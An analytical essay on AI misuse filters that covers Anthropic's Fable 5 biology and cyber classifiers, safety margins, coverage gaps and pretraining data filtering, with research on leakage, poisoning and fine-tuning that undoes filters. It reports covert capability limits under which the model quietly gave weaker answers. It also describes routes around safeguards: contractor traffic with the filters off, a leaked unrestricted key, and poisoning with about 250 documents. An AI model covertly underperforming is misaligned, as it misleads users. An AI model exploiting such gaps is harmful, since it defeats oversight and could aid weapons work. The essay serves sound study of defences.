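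The checks cover files, search results and anything else that reaches the model, as well as what the user types, so an attached document can trigger a fallback even when the question is harmless. Filtering the training data does not keep hazardous facts out of prompts, but the filter on requests has a chance to catch them.

Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology filter blocks before the model has written anything. The company says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The fee hardly matters to someone who sets off the filter once by accident, but it adds up for someone who sends thousands of variations, so it serves the same purpose as a limit on the number of attempts.

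### A margin on the safe side

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's stated reasons are that its own tests showed the model could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon, and that dangerous and useful work in biology often look alike. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic parts of snake venom. A malicious user can present a dangerous task as research of this kind.

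Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the band of content that is very likely harmless but that the filter blocks anyway. In a post on the model's cybersecurity filters, the company says that it can adjust the width of this margin and that it made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. On the selection curve, this means it set L50 well below the level of hazard it wanted to stop. Similarly, a skipper who had to keep every legal-sized fish would use a very fine mesh and haul up many undersized fish.

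That post sorts requests about computer security into four categories.

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Making ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing an organisation's defences by breaking in | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing systems that anyone can reach | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
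| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw in a program | Allow, though some false alarms will occur |

The margin covers much of the third row and some of the fourth. Anthropic doesn't consider the third row very dangerous, but it blocks part of that row because some requests from the second row would otherwise get through with the milder ones. A classifier with smaller errors could provide the same protection with a narrower margin.

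The line between rows also depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that no other widely available model could find, but let it find the rest because defenders need to know about them. As other models improve, the same request moves from the second row to the third. Anthropic gives the example of a model that finds a notorious flaw from 2021. This would have helped an attacker seriously at the time, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it gives no advantage today because every scanner detects it. A cod's length doesn't depend on what other boats catch, but a request's row can change in this way, so a filter of this kind needs regular adjustment even if its classifier never changes.

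### The complaints at launch

Users objected within hours of the release, mostly to hidden limits on help with AI development rather than to the biology filter. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that they had found these limits described deep in the model's 319-page safety document. When Fable 5 detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, it would give weaker answers without telling the user. Anthropic expected these limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. That figure excludes biology, where the filter was far broader.

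The company apologised within about a day and said it would make these limits visible. Visibility helps with setting the threshold as well as with trust, because a user who sees a fallback notice can report a false alarm. Anthropic requests such reports on its help page so that it can narrow the filter. Someone who gets a quietly weakened answer is more likely to conclude that the model is poor at the subject, and the developer never learns of the mistake.

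The openly announced filters drew milder criticism. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Dianne Na Penn, who heads product management for the company's research, acknowledged at the release that the filters would block some harmless requests at first. Anthropic says it knew that biologists would find the model frustrating, but that the alternative was to withhold it from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

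Starting strict and loosening later is the reverse of the gradual tightening that Suuronen and colleagues recommended for Baltic cod. A developer has more reason to start strict than a fishery manager does, because a cod stock may recover after a year in which the mesh was too small and young fish died, but nobody can take back an answer that helped someone make a weapon. Fishing crews also work their own nets and can tamper with them. Anthropic runs the filter on its own computers, so an annoyed biologist can switch to another company's model but can't loosen the filter.

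### The August revision

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. People asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology should now rarely trigger one. Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, still go to Opus 5, and the company says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. But in October the help page said that the filter diverts "a large fraction" of dual-use biology queries, which implies that Fable 5 answers some of them.

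The announcement does not give the rate from which the 85% reduction was measured. If the biology filter used to fire on 1% of all requests, it would now fire on 0.15%. If it used to fire on 5%, it would now fire on 0.75%, and that filter alone would still fire 15 times as often as the January 2026 classifiers did on ordinary traffic.

The announcement has no figure for misses either. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but doesn't say how often it failed to. Readers therefore can't tell how much protection, if any, the company gave up to reduce false alarms.

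Anthropic seems to have achieved the fall by both sharpening the curve and shifting it. It spent several weeks rewriting the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It generated new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier, which it says became better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. Anthropic also shows the boundary in a different place, with much of the old safety margin now on the permitted side.

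In the logistic model, moving the threshold multiplies the odds of a block by the same factor for every item. Suppose the old filter blocked 90% of harmless biology questions and the new one blocks 13.5%, an 85% fall. The odds of a block fell from 9:1 to about 0.16:1, a factor of 58. If Anthropic had only moved the threshold, a hazardous request that the old filter missed one time in 1,000 would now get through about one time in 18.

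The real loss is probably much smaller, because the retrained classifier has learned exceptions for particular harmless subjects. An exception for questions about lab results removes many false alarms without making it easier to ask about growing a virus. But the invented case shows why we can't tell whether a filter has improved from a large fall in false alarms without also knowing how the number of misses changed.

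Experience since the release provides little evidence about this. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes people who misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026, and nearly all of the cases involved the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Effective filters on Fable 5 could explain that pattern, but so could the dates, since Fable 5 was on sale only for the last part of the period. The report can also include only misuse that Anthropic noticed.

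### When developers do publish misses

Anthropic has also given such figures for a classifier it built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration for conversations about nuclear weapons. The agency's specialists, who had spent a year testing Claude models, supplied a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic reports that in a test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms.

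The test had only a few hundred prompts, all written by a language model. Anthropic reports an overall accuracy of 96.2%. If every error was a miss, the 5.2% of worrying prompts that the classifier missed were 3.8% of the whole set, so about 73% of the prompts were worrying. In a set of 300, roughly 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of 3% or more. That rate would produce a huge number of false alarms on real traffic, where conversations about nuclear weapons are rare.

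During a period of news about the Middle East, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations that were only about current events. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a further step that summarises many flagged conversations together, which gives a reviewer context that a single exchange lacks. The classifier also correctly flagged prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Most conversations never reach the classifier, because it monitors only a percentage of traffic.

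OpenAI's 2025 system card for its o3 and o4-mini models describes a monitor, itself a reasoning model, that reads answers and blocks dangerous ones. Testers spent about 1,000 hours collecting 309 unsafe conversations on biological threats, and in a simulation the monitor missed four of them, a recall of 98.7%. With so few misses, the true miss rate on such conversations could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3%. OpenAI noted that the test did not include people who change their approach after a block. Later that year, it described a two-stage system for GPT-5, in which a fast classifier picks out anything about biology and a slower model judges the selected answers.

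These rates can't be compared, because each company chose its own test items and its own definition of hazard. The companies also differ in who controls the threshold. Google and Microsoft let customers choose among settings for filters on general categories such as hate speech and violence. Users of Fable 5 can turn off the automatic switch to a weaker model, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation, but they can't turn off the biology filter. Withholding that control is reasonable where a miss harms people other than the customer.

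Determined users sometimes get past every kind of filter, so Anthropic combines its classifiers with access controls, safety training of the model and later review of conversations.

### Holding the model back

In November 2026 Anthropic took the course it had rejected in June. Its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had recently stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the reason, which was that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Eadicicco (2026) also reported the pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in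 training the next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay. The passage about the classifiers gives no figure for the standard or the shortfall.

In this passage, Amodei doesn't explain why a model shouldn't launch with another very wide margin, but the selection curve suggests two reasons. A more capable model does more harm with each miss, so M rises and the acceptable threshold falls. If the classifier's errors stay the same size, the filter then blocks more and more harmless work, until the model is of little use in the fields where it is strongest. A wide margin is also poor protection against dangerous requests that the classifier scores as thoroughly harmless. A somewhat lower threshold will still let them through, so catching them requires a better classifier.

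People who already have access to a model can still use it when it is withheld from the public. The same passage says Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. The need to monitor people inside the company, or working for it, had become clear in the summer.

### Traffic the filter never saw

Even a filter with an excellent selection curve cannot stop hazardous requests that bypass it. On 14 August 2026, a week after the announcement about biology fallbacks, Anthropic disclosed a gap of this kind in its *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic pays outside contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers, and uses the ratings to improve the models. Its filters against biological weapons did not run on any of these conversations from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with such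 filters, until April 2026.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access without the filters and produced around 133 million exchanges, or some 2,700 each. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. The firms that hired the contractors, not Anthropic, were responsible for vetting them. According to the *Risk Report*, many of these firms could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for. A footnote concedes that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them.

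The cause was a single Anthropic flag that marked traffic as internal and was set on the contractors' platforms. The flag turned off both blocking and logging, so no alert reached a reviewer. If it had turned off only blocking, the classifier would still have recorded what it would have stopped, and someone might have noticed within days.

In fishing terms, the contact probability for this traffic was zero. The effect on the total leak depends on how many hazardous requests took that route, which nobody knows. The table assumes that 2% of hazardous requests go round the filter.

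| Share the filter catches of what it sees | Leak if it sees everything | Leak if 2% go round it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 11.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 3.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2.1% |

A gap in coverage causes only a small share of the leak from a mediocre filter, but nearly all of the leak from a very good one. Improving the very good filter's classifier therefore achieves almost nothing until the gap is closed. Similarly, changing the mesh of an escape window has little effect if most fish swim past the window.

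Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5, another of its models, read every message that people had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content.

| Source of the transcripts flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same system | 757 |
| Deliberate safety tests by contractors | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

The review found no clearly concerning misuse among the remaining 62. That is good evidence that the gap did not lead to many dangerous requests, but weaker evidence that there were none, because the review was itself a filter that misses some cases. It also covered only what users wrote, not the model's answers. Anthropic says that skilled attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so the model's answer to such a request may reveal more than the request itself.

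A late review can't replace a filter that works at the time. If the review had found that a contractor got real help with a weapon, that help would have been up to a year old. The review can still correct the record. Constantin reports that Anthropic downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February, when the gap was still open.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with Anthropic that the greatest worry is what the episode implies about other gaps that nobody has found. Anthropic's *Risk Report* describes another gap, in which a small number of contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners. Anthropic checked the logs and considers the risk low. thezvi writes that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had literally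 gone around them. thezvi still accepts the *Risk Report*'s overall rating of the biological risk as low but not negligible.

The two gaps that the *Risk Report* describes affected people with special access, for whom exceptions tend to accumulate. Testers need to see what a model does without its filters, and engineers need to run it in ways that would set off alarms. Each exception is sensible at first but can later cover more people than intended. The Baltic codend rules had the same weakness, since crews could misuse attachments that the law allowed.

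### Openings left on purpose

Some gaps in a hazard filter are deliberate. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life sciences professionals access to several Claude models, including Mythos, with more permissive biology filters. A Cyber Verification Program does something similar on Opus models for people with a legitimate defensive purpose. Anthropic says it wants to give researchers access to Fable 5's full biology abilities in the same way.

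A trusted-access programme resembles an escape window in a fishing net. In both cases the main barrier stops some things that should get through, and the designer adds an opening instead of making the whole barrier coarser. But the window sorts fish by size, as the codend does, whereas trusted access sorts requests by who is making them. Anthropic says of high-risk security work that the difference between a legitimate request and a harmful one is often who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A classifier that receives only the text of a request can't tell the two apart.

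Vetting users can change whether a filter should block a question, as the formula for the harm from mistakes shows. Suppose a miss does 100,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, so that the filter should block anything with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being malicious. If one in 10,000 members of the public who ask a certain question about viruses means harm, the filter should block the question. If vetting turns away 99 of every 100 malicious applicants and none of the honest ones, the rate among approved users is about one in a million, and the filter should let them ask it. If vetting turns away only half of the malicious applicants, the rate is one in 20,000, and letting the question through does more harm than good.

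So the safety of the opening depends on the vetting, and the contractor episode showed how weak vetting can be when a company leaves it to others. Malicious users may also be more common among applicants than among the public, because they would look for a programme that relaxes the filters. The fishing-net model does not account for this, because fish do not disguise their size to get through a window.

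Like the window, the programmes also help only those who reach them. A student, a researcher at a small institute or a doctor with an unusual question may never apply, and then the ordinary filter's threshold is the only one that affects them. The August revision helped these people more than an access programme could.

Outside organisations that test models before release also get access with reduced safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, after incidents in such organisations' systems, the company asked all of them to commit to a set of best practices. Anthropic is also building controls to prevent its own employees from accidentally running AI agents with weakened safeguards.

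## Does a small leak give the capability back?

When a trawl loses 1% of its large cod, the crew loses about 1% of the large cod's total value. A model's capability isn't proportional to the number of documents in its training data. The first document on a subject may add a great deal, while the thousandth may only repeat earlier ones. A filter that catches 99% of hazardous documents may therefore remove much less than 99% of the hazardous capability.

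Suppose a fact appears in k documents, and the filter misses each one independently with probability m. Then

P(at least one copy gets through) = 1 − (1 − m)^k

If a filter misses 1% of the documents it should remove, a fact that appears in 10 of them has about a 10% chance of getting through at least once. At 100 documents the chance is 63%, and at 500 it is over 99%. The filter therefore blocks obscure facts much more reliably than well-known ones. But a model may need several copies to learn a fact, and only experiments can show how many.

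### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues tested this using Spanish in place of a dangerous subject. They trained a small, 64-million-parameter model on simple stories in English and Spanish and tried to stop it from learning Spanish. Because they knew which stories were Spanish, they could set the filter's miss rate exactly by leaving a chosen share of those stories in the training set. They raised that share from one run to the next.

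The measure was loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A higher loss means worse predictions, so a high loss on Spanish meant the filter had worked. With ordinary filtering, the loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a few Spanish stories slipped through.

A few missed stories still contain a lot of text. The full set held about 720 million tokens of Spanish, so a filter that missed 1% would leave about 7 million.

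A language may also be unusually easy to recover from the little text that a filter misses. Every Spanish sentence gives practice in the same grammar and common words. The Spanish stories were also machine translations of the English ones, so the English training data already contained their plots. A paper on one virus teaches less about another virus, so a few missed documents probably restore less of a subject that consists of many separate facts.

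### Confining what gets through

Shilov and colleagues propose a method, selective gradient masking, that tolerates misses by controlling where the model stores the target knowledge. Each training step involves calculating a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment each parameter needs. The method reserves a small part of the network for the target domain and blocks some of these adjustments. In the bilingual model, the reserved part of each layer was one of its 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of its 2,048 other units.

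| Text | Parameters that training adjusts |
|---|---|
| Labelled as Spanish | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as English | Only the others, with the reserved ones switched off |
| Unlabelled | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes the Spanish stored there.

Spanish that the classifier missed is in the third row, so it could in principle change any parameter. But the labelled Spanish has already made the reserved part good at Spanish, so the model tends to use that part for unlabelled Spanish too. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring the gradients, and found that unlabelled Spanish mainly adjusted the reserved parameters, while unlabelled English mainly adjusted the others.

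To measure the remaining leak, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English text plus known amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's loss. They then trained a masked model with 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. In effect, less than 1% of the missed Spanish had leaked into the remaining parameters. To do as well, an ordinary filter could miss no more than about 0.13% of the Spanish.

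The drawback of this protection is that the masked model predicted English slightly worse than the filtered models did. In a second test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and made biology the target. Masking lowered the model's general performance as much as training with about 5% to 6% less computing would have. But it removed more biology than leaving out every biology article did, and even more than a filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

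The developer also has to train on the hazardous text, so someone could steal the complete model before the deletion. Shilov and colleagues see having both a complete and a reduced version as an advantage, because trusted users could have the complete one. Encouragingly, leakage fell as they increased the model size from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but even their largest models were far too small for tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP.

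### Random errors and a torn net

Rathi and Radford tested how much classifier errors matter when the target is medicine. They took the labels from their best token classifier and flipped some of them at random. Some medical tokens therefore stayed in the training set, and some harmless ones were lost. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. If r is the probability of a flip, then

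error rate = 0.11 × (1 − r) + 0.89 × r

Flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective. At higher error rates, further errors mattered less, presumably because the filter already had little effect.

A random flip is like a tear in the netting, which lets out fish of any length. If the original filter blocks an item with probability P, then after the flips

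P(blocked) = P × (1 − r) + (1 − P) × r

With r at 5%, the filter lets through at least 5% of every kind of text, however plainly medical. In the logistic model, items far above the threshold almost never get through. A real classifier probably makes more of its mistakes on borderline text, so the experiment may overstate the harm that a given error rate does. But real errors can also cluster. If a classifier misses a whole branch of medicine, a model may learn more from that coherent body of text than from the same number of scattered words.

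### What a lower threshold costs

A developer who can't improve the classifier can lower the threshold, as Glarou and Jaggi did with their filter for medical documents. At the threshold with the best F1 score, the filter would have left 15% of medical documents in the training set. They lowered the threshold until the filter removed a fifth of all the text. That left 1% of the medical documents, but more than half of the documents it removed were not medical.

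Their F1 score of 0.78 implies that about 72% of the documents removed at the original threshold would have been medical. For every 100 medical documents in the set, the filter would therefore have removed 85, along with about 33 others. At the lower threshold it removed 99, along with about 121 others, which is about six more harmless documents for each additional medical one.

Rathi and Radford's claim that a low threshold can make up for a poor classifier depends on large models learning the harmless subjects from the remaining text. Their evidence for poor classifiers is indirect, because in this experiment they varied the threshold of their best classifier. A lower threshold also would not correct the randomly flipped labels, which stay wrong at any threshold.

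If a large model can learn biology from the text that survives a harsh filter, it may also learn medicine from the little medical text that the filter misses. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters, but they suggest that the trend could be "U-shaped" because sufficiently large models might pick up dangerous capabilities from the few samples that slip through. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

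Large models can learn from poor material. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that such models gained something useful even from web pages whose words had been shuffled.

### Number or share?

A developer needs to know whether to limit the number of hazardous documents that get through the filter or their share of the training set. Suppose one document in 10,000 is hazardous and the filter misses 1% of these. It lets through 100 hazardous documents in a set of 100 million and 2,000 in a set of 2 billion, which is about one in a million both times. If the share determines what the model learns, the same filter is good enough for both sets, but if the number does, the larger set needs a filter with a twentieth of the miss rate to let through only 100.

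Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of malicious documents mattered, rather than their share of the training data. As few as 250 corrupted models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred were not enough. Shilov and colleagues conclude that larger models need increasingly accurate classifiers.

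Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, found that the share of unsafe pictures in the training data mattered. They trained the same image generator separately on seven sets of captioned, computer-made pictures. An automatic judge had marked 96,000 of about 8 million pictures (1.2%) as unsafe because they showed nudity, violence, weapons or other harmful content. The researchers removed these pictures, duplicated them or drew smaller samples to vary the number and share of unsafe pictures across the sets. Each finished model produced 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to draw out something unsafe, and the judge counted the unsafe results.

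| Training pictures | Unsafe pictures among them | Unsafe share | Unsafe results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 8 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| 9 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,000 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |

When the same 96,000 unsafe pictures were mixed into 8 million pictures, 20.6% of the model's results were unsafe. When they were mixed into 1 million, 26.2% were. When the share of unsafe pictures stayed at 1.2%, reducing the set from 8 million to 1 million made no significant difference. The rate of unsafe results was higher with only 100,000 pictures, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety.

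However, every model trained for 100,000 steps of 256 pictures, or 25.6 million viewings. Each unsafe picture came up about three times in training on the 8-million set and about 26 times on the 1-million set, so the second model saw unsafe pictures eight times as often. In this design, the share of unsafe pictures determines how many times the model sees them, so the result could still be an effect of the number of viewings.

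Friedrich and colleagues trained another model for twice as long on a set with 0.6% unsafe pictures, which doubled the number of times it saw unsafe pictures without changing their share of the set. The rate of unsafe results rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the share with the original length of training raised the rate by 1.6 points. This suggests that the share matters more than the number of viewings, but it rests on a single long run, and the extra viewings were repeats of the same pictures, which may teach a model little. Friedrich and colleagues limit their claim to a fixed amount of training.

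### Why both results can be right

The two studies measured different kinds of learning. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, the malicious documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Ordinary text doesn't contain the phrase, so adding more of it does little to weaken that association. Friedrich and colleagues measured how often a model answers a suggestive prompt with an unsafe picture. Safe pictures teach the model other ways to answer similar prompts, so the ratio of safe to unsafe pictures matters.

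Specific hazardous knowledge seems closer to the trigger phrase. If only a few documents explain how to do something dangerous, a billion pages on other subjects don't contradict them. A developer would therefore be wise to assume that the number of hazardous documents matters, and that a larger training set needs a better filter. But 250 is not a safe limit, because the malicious documents all taught the same simple response, while 250 hazardous documents could teach many different things, some of which a model might learn from fewer documents.

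The studies also differ in how the effect grows. The malicious-document attack failed below a minimum amount, so a very small leak did no visible harm. In the picture study, the first few unsafe pictures did the most damage per picture. Raising the unsafe share from zero to 9.6% added 9.8 points to the rate of unsafe results, and the first 1.2% accounted for 4 of those points. A filter that cut the share from 9.6% to 1.2% would therefore remove almost nine tenths of the unsafe pictures but prevent only about three fifths of the extra unsafe results.

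### What remains with no leak at all

The model trained on the set with no flagged pictures still produced unsafe results 16.6% of the time. Unsafe pictures that the judge had missed might explain this, so Friedrich and colleagues tried a much stricter filter that kept a picture only if four judges all called it safe. This removed another 14.7% of the pictures, but the rate of unsafe results fell only to 13.6%.

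Even that fall may be partly due to chance. When Friedrich and colleagues trained the 0% model five times with different random starting points, the average rate ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%. Unsafe pictures that the first judge missed are unlikely to account for most of the remaining unsafe results, because at least two of the three additional judges flagged only 1% of the pictures it had passed. Training on photographs from the web did not help either, as a model trained on 1.5 million of them, after the same filtering, produced 23.1% unsafe results.

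The height of this floor depends on the judge, with the four judges' figures for the 0% model ranging from about 9% to 19%. The floor applies mainly to prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures, since ordinary prompts gave about 1% unsafe results whatever the training set contained. Replacing the part of the system that interprets the prompt with one designed for safety lowered the floor to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the model can combine safe parts into unsafe pictures, in which case no filter on individual pictures could remove the floor entirely.

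Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the 0% model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four judges considered safe, and its rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, nearly as high as the rate that the model trained on 9.6% unsafe pictures had before any fine-tuning. They suggest that the fine-tuning made the model better at producing realistic pictures of every kind, including unsafe ones.

### How much later training undoes a filter

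Fine-tuning on the target domain is a more direct way to undo a filter. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their filtered medical models on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1 billion parameters, this took only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and two to three training steps. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models still resisted such fine-tuning after 305 million tokens of hazardous biology, about 3,000 times as many.

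Much of the difference comes from how much the models still had to learn. Before fine-tuning, the filtered model's loss on PubMed was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's, so it typically gave the correct next token about 81% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it (exp(−0.21) ≈ 0.81). Most words in a medical paper are ordinary English or general scientific prose, which both models had already learned.

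A model can also improve its predictions by learning how PubMed papers are written, without learning much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi's tests on medical questions suggest that this happened. They measured the probability each model gave to the correct answers and compared it with the unfiltered model's. The table converts their results for models with 521 million parameters into the typical probability per token, as a share of the unfiltered model's.

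| Model | Before fine-tuning | When it matched the unfiltered model on PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 25% | 21% |
| Filtered, with training against medicine | 0.5% | 10% |

The filtered model had caught up at predicting papers but was, if anything, slightly worse at answering questions. The two smaller models that Glarou and Jaggi tested this way also showed no recovery on the questions. So the 100,000 tokens restored the style of a medical paper more than its content. O'Brien and colleagues judged their models by accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, which are harder to get right by learning a style.

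The attacks also differed in strength. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) that restored the loss in the fewest steps. For the largest filtered model, the best rate was 50 times the one O'Brien and colleagues used, although rates are hard to compare between training methods. A more aggressive attack might have undone O'Brien's filter with fewer tokens. O'Brien's models were also larger, with 6.9 billion parameters, and had trained on 550 billion tokens instead of about 20 billion, so the unfiltered model was probably harder to match.

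The Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues falls between the two. Their filtered models needed 85 to 92 million tokens of biology to match the unfiltered model's loss. Shilov and colleagues measured loss, as Glarou and Jaggi did, but their training, fine-tuning and test text all came from Wikipedia, so the models had no new style to learn. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the full set, or about 137 million. Relearning it therefore took roughly two thirds as much biology text as the filter had removed, which suggests that an attacker would have to redo a substantial amount of training.

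Someone who wants to misuse a model needs useful answers more than fluent medical prose, so the 100,000-token figure makes filtering look weaker than it is. The figure does show that a developer should not rely on text loss alone to decide whether a filter still works after fine-tuning.

Glarou and Jaggi's own method, which adds training steps that make the model worse at medicine, held up better on both measures. At 1 billion parameters, the model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up on PubMed. At 521 million parameters, the model was still much worse at medical questions when it caught up on PubMed (second row of the table). The extra steps increase training compute by about 2%.

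They acknowledge that 2 million tokens is still a small amount of text. Their method also depends on the classifier's accuracy. The model still learns from medical documents the classifier misses, and the extra steps counteract this only if their effect spreads beyond the documents used in those steps. If the classifier wrongly marks a harmless document as strongly medical, the developer may train the model against knowledge it was meant to keep.

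## Can harmless pieces that pass the filter add up to a dangerous capability?

A hazard filter scores each item by itself. If the danger lies in a combination, every piece may deserve its low score, and the filter can pass them all without misclassifying any of them. This is sub-threshold passage, so a more accurate classifier would not help. A developer can't simply screen the combinations either. O'Brien and colleagues' main training phase used about 410 million documents, which form some 84 quadrillion pairs, and a dangerous combination might need more than two documents. Output filters have the same weakness, because answers that pass individually can still add up to dangerous help.

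### The mosaic theory

US lawyers know this argument as the mosaic theory. The legal scholar David Pozen, quoted in the online law forum Just Security, defines it as the idea that pieces of information of little or no use on their own "can take on added significance" when combined. A duty roster, a fuel order and a hotel booking might each reveal nothing, but together they could show the date of an operation.

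Federal agencies use the theory mainly to withhold documents that people request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records. In a 1982 article about the theory, William Webster, then director of the FBI, described a bureau test called "Operation Mosaic", as Judge Williams recalls in a later court opinion. Agencies relied on the theory more aggressively after the attacks of September 2001.

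The theory's critics mostly accept that it is true. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, calls it "essentially valid" but objects that agencies have applied it in "unfalsifiable" ways that are open to abuse. An agency can claim that an enemy might combine almost any document with something else, and nobody outside the agency can show otherwise. Pozen therefore wanted judges to examine such claims more closely. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, also finds the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact but notes that people usually offer it as an argument. The FBI's own thinking about the theory has been hard to obtain. According to Justia's *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), an appeals court found that the bureau had not adequately explained its response to a request for its records on the subject.

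The same objection applies to hazard filters. Almost any page of chemistry could contribute to some dangerous capability, so a developer who removes everything that might contribute has no obvious place to stop. But a developer has an advantage over a judge, because researchers can test whether a model combines harmless pieces into a dangerous capability.

### A city worked out from distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model could infer a censored fact from hints scattered through its training data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between "City 50337" and various known cities. City 50337 was Paris, but no statement identified it. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not get the answer from a near neighbour. The distances also contained some random error.

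They did this with five hidden cities, using 5,045 examples for each, and repeated the training ten times. When asked for the name of a hidden city, the models gave the right one 56% of the time on average. The models could also use what they had inferred when choosing between a food from the right country and foods from neighbouring countries, putting 57% of the probability on the right food.

The models probably made the inference during training, where no one could read it. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the statements into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, without letting it reason in writing, it essentially failed to make the inference.

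Hints of this kind are hard to censor because they are redundant. Distances to three known cities are normally enough to locate a point on the globe. A filter that removed 99% of the statements about Paris would still leave about 50, far more than the geometry requires. However, Treutlein and colleagues did not test how few are enough for a model.

The ability was unreliable, particularly in the smaller model and on more complex problems. GPT-3.5 could often define a simple function such as x + 14 after seeing only its inputs and outputs, but it struggled with more complicated ones. When the examples came from an unnamed mixture of two functions, it identified the pair more often than chance but still did poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of the time were unlikely to make the much harder inferences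 that a real hazard would require.

Both models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so that conclusion may no longer hold. *Connecting the Dots* has another limitation that would remain even with better models. GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris, including its location and food, and lacked only the link between Paris and a made-up label. A filter that removes a whole subject also removes much of the background a model would need to interpret the hints.

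*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the finding to models that use facts stated in earlier training text to make inferences about later examples. Casper and colleagues still list it as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge, in practical settings, from harmless data that a filter has approved. They also ask how much data this would take, how good the data would have to be, and how the answer changes with model size. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models without any labelled viral proteins, and the models still improved at predicting viral ones, which is closer to a real hazard than inferring a hidden city.

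### Text about a danger and text that teaches it

A classifier judges what a text is about (its content), but what matters for the finished model is how much the text changes what the model can do (its influence). A newspaper history of a weapons programme is plainly about a danger but may not teach anyone how to do anything. A description of standard laboratory methods may supply part of the skill needed to make a weapon without ever mentioning one.

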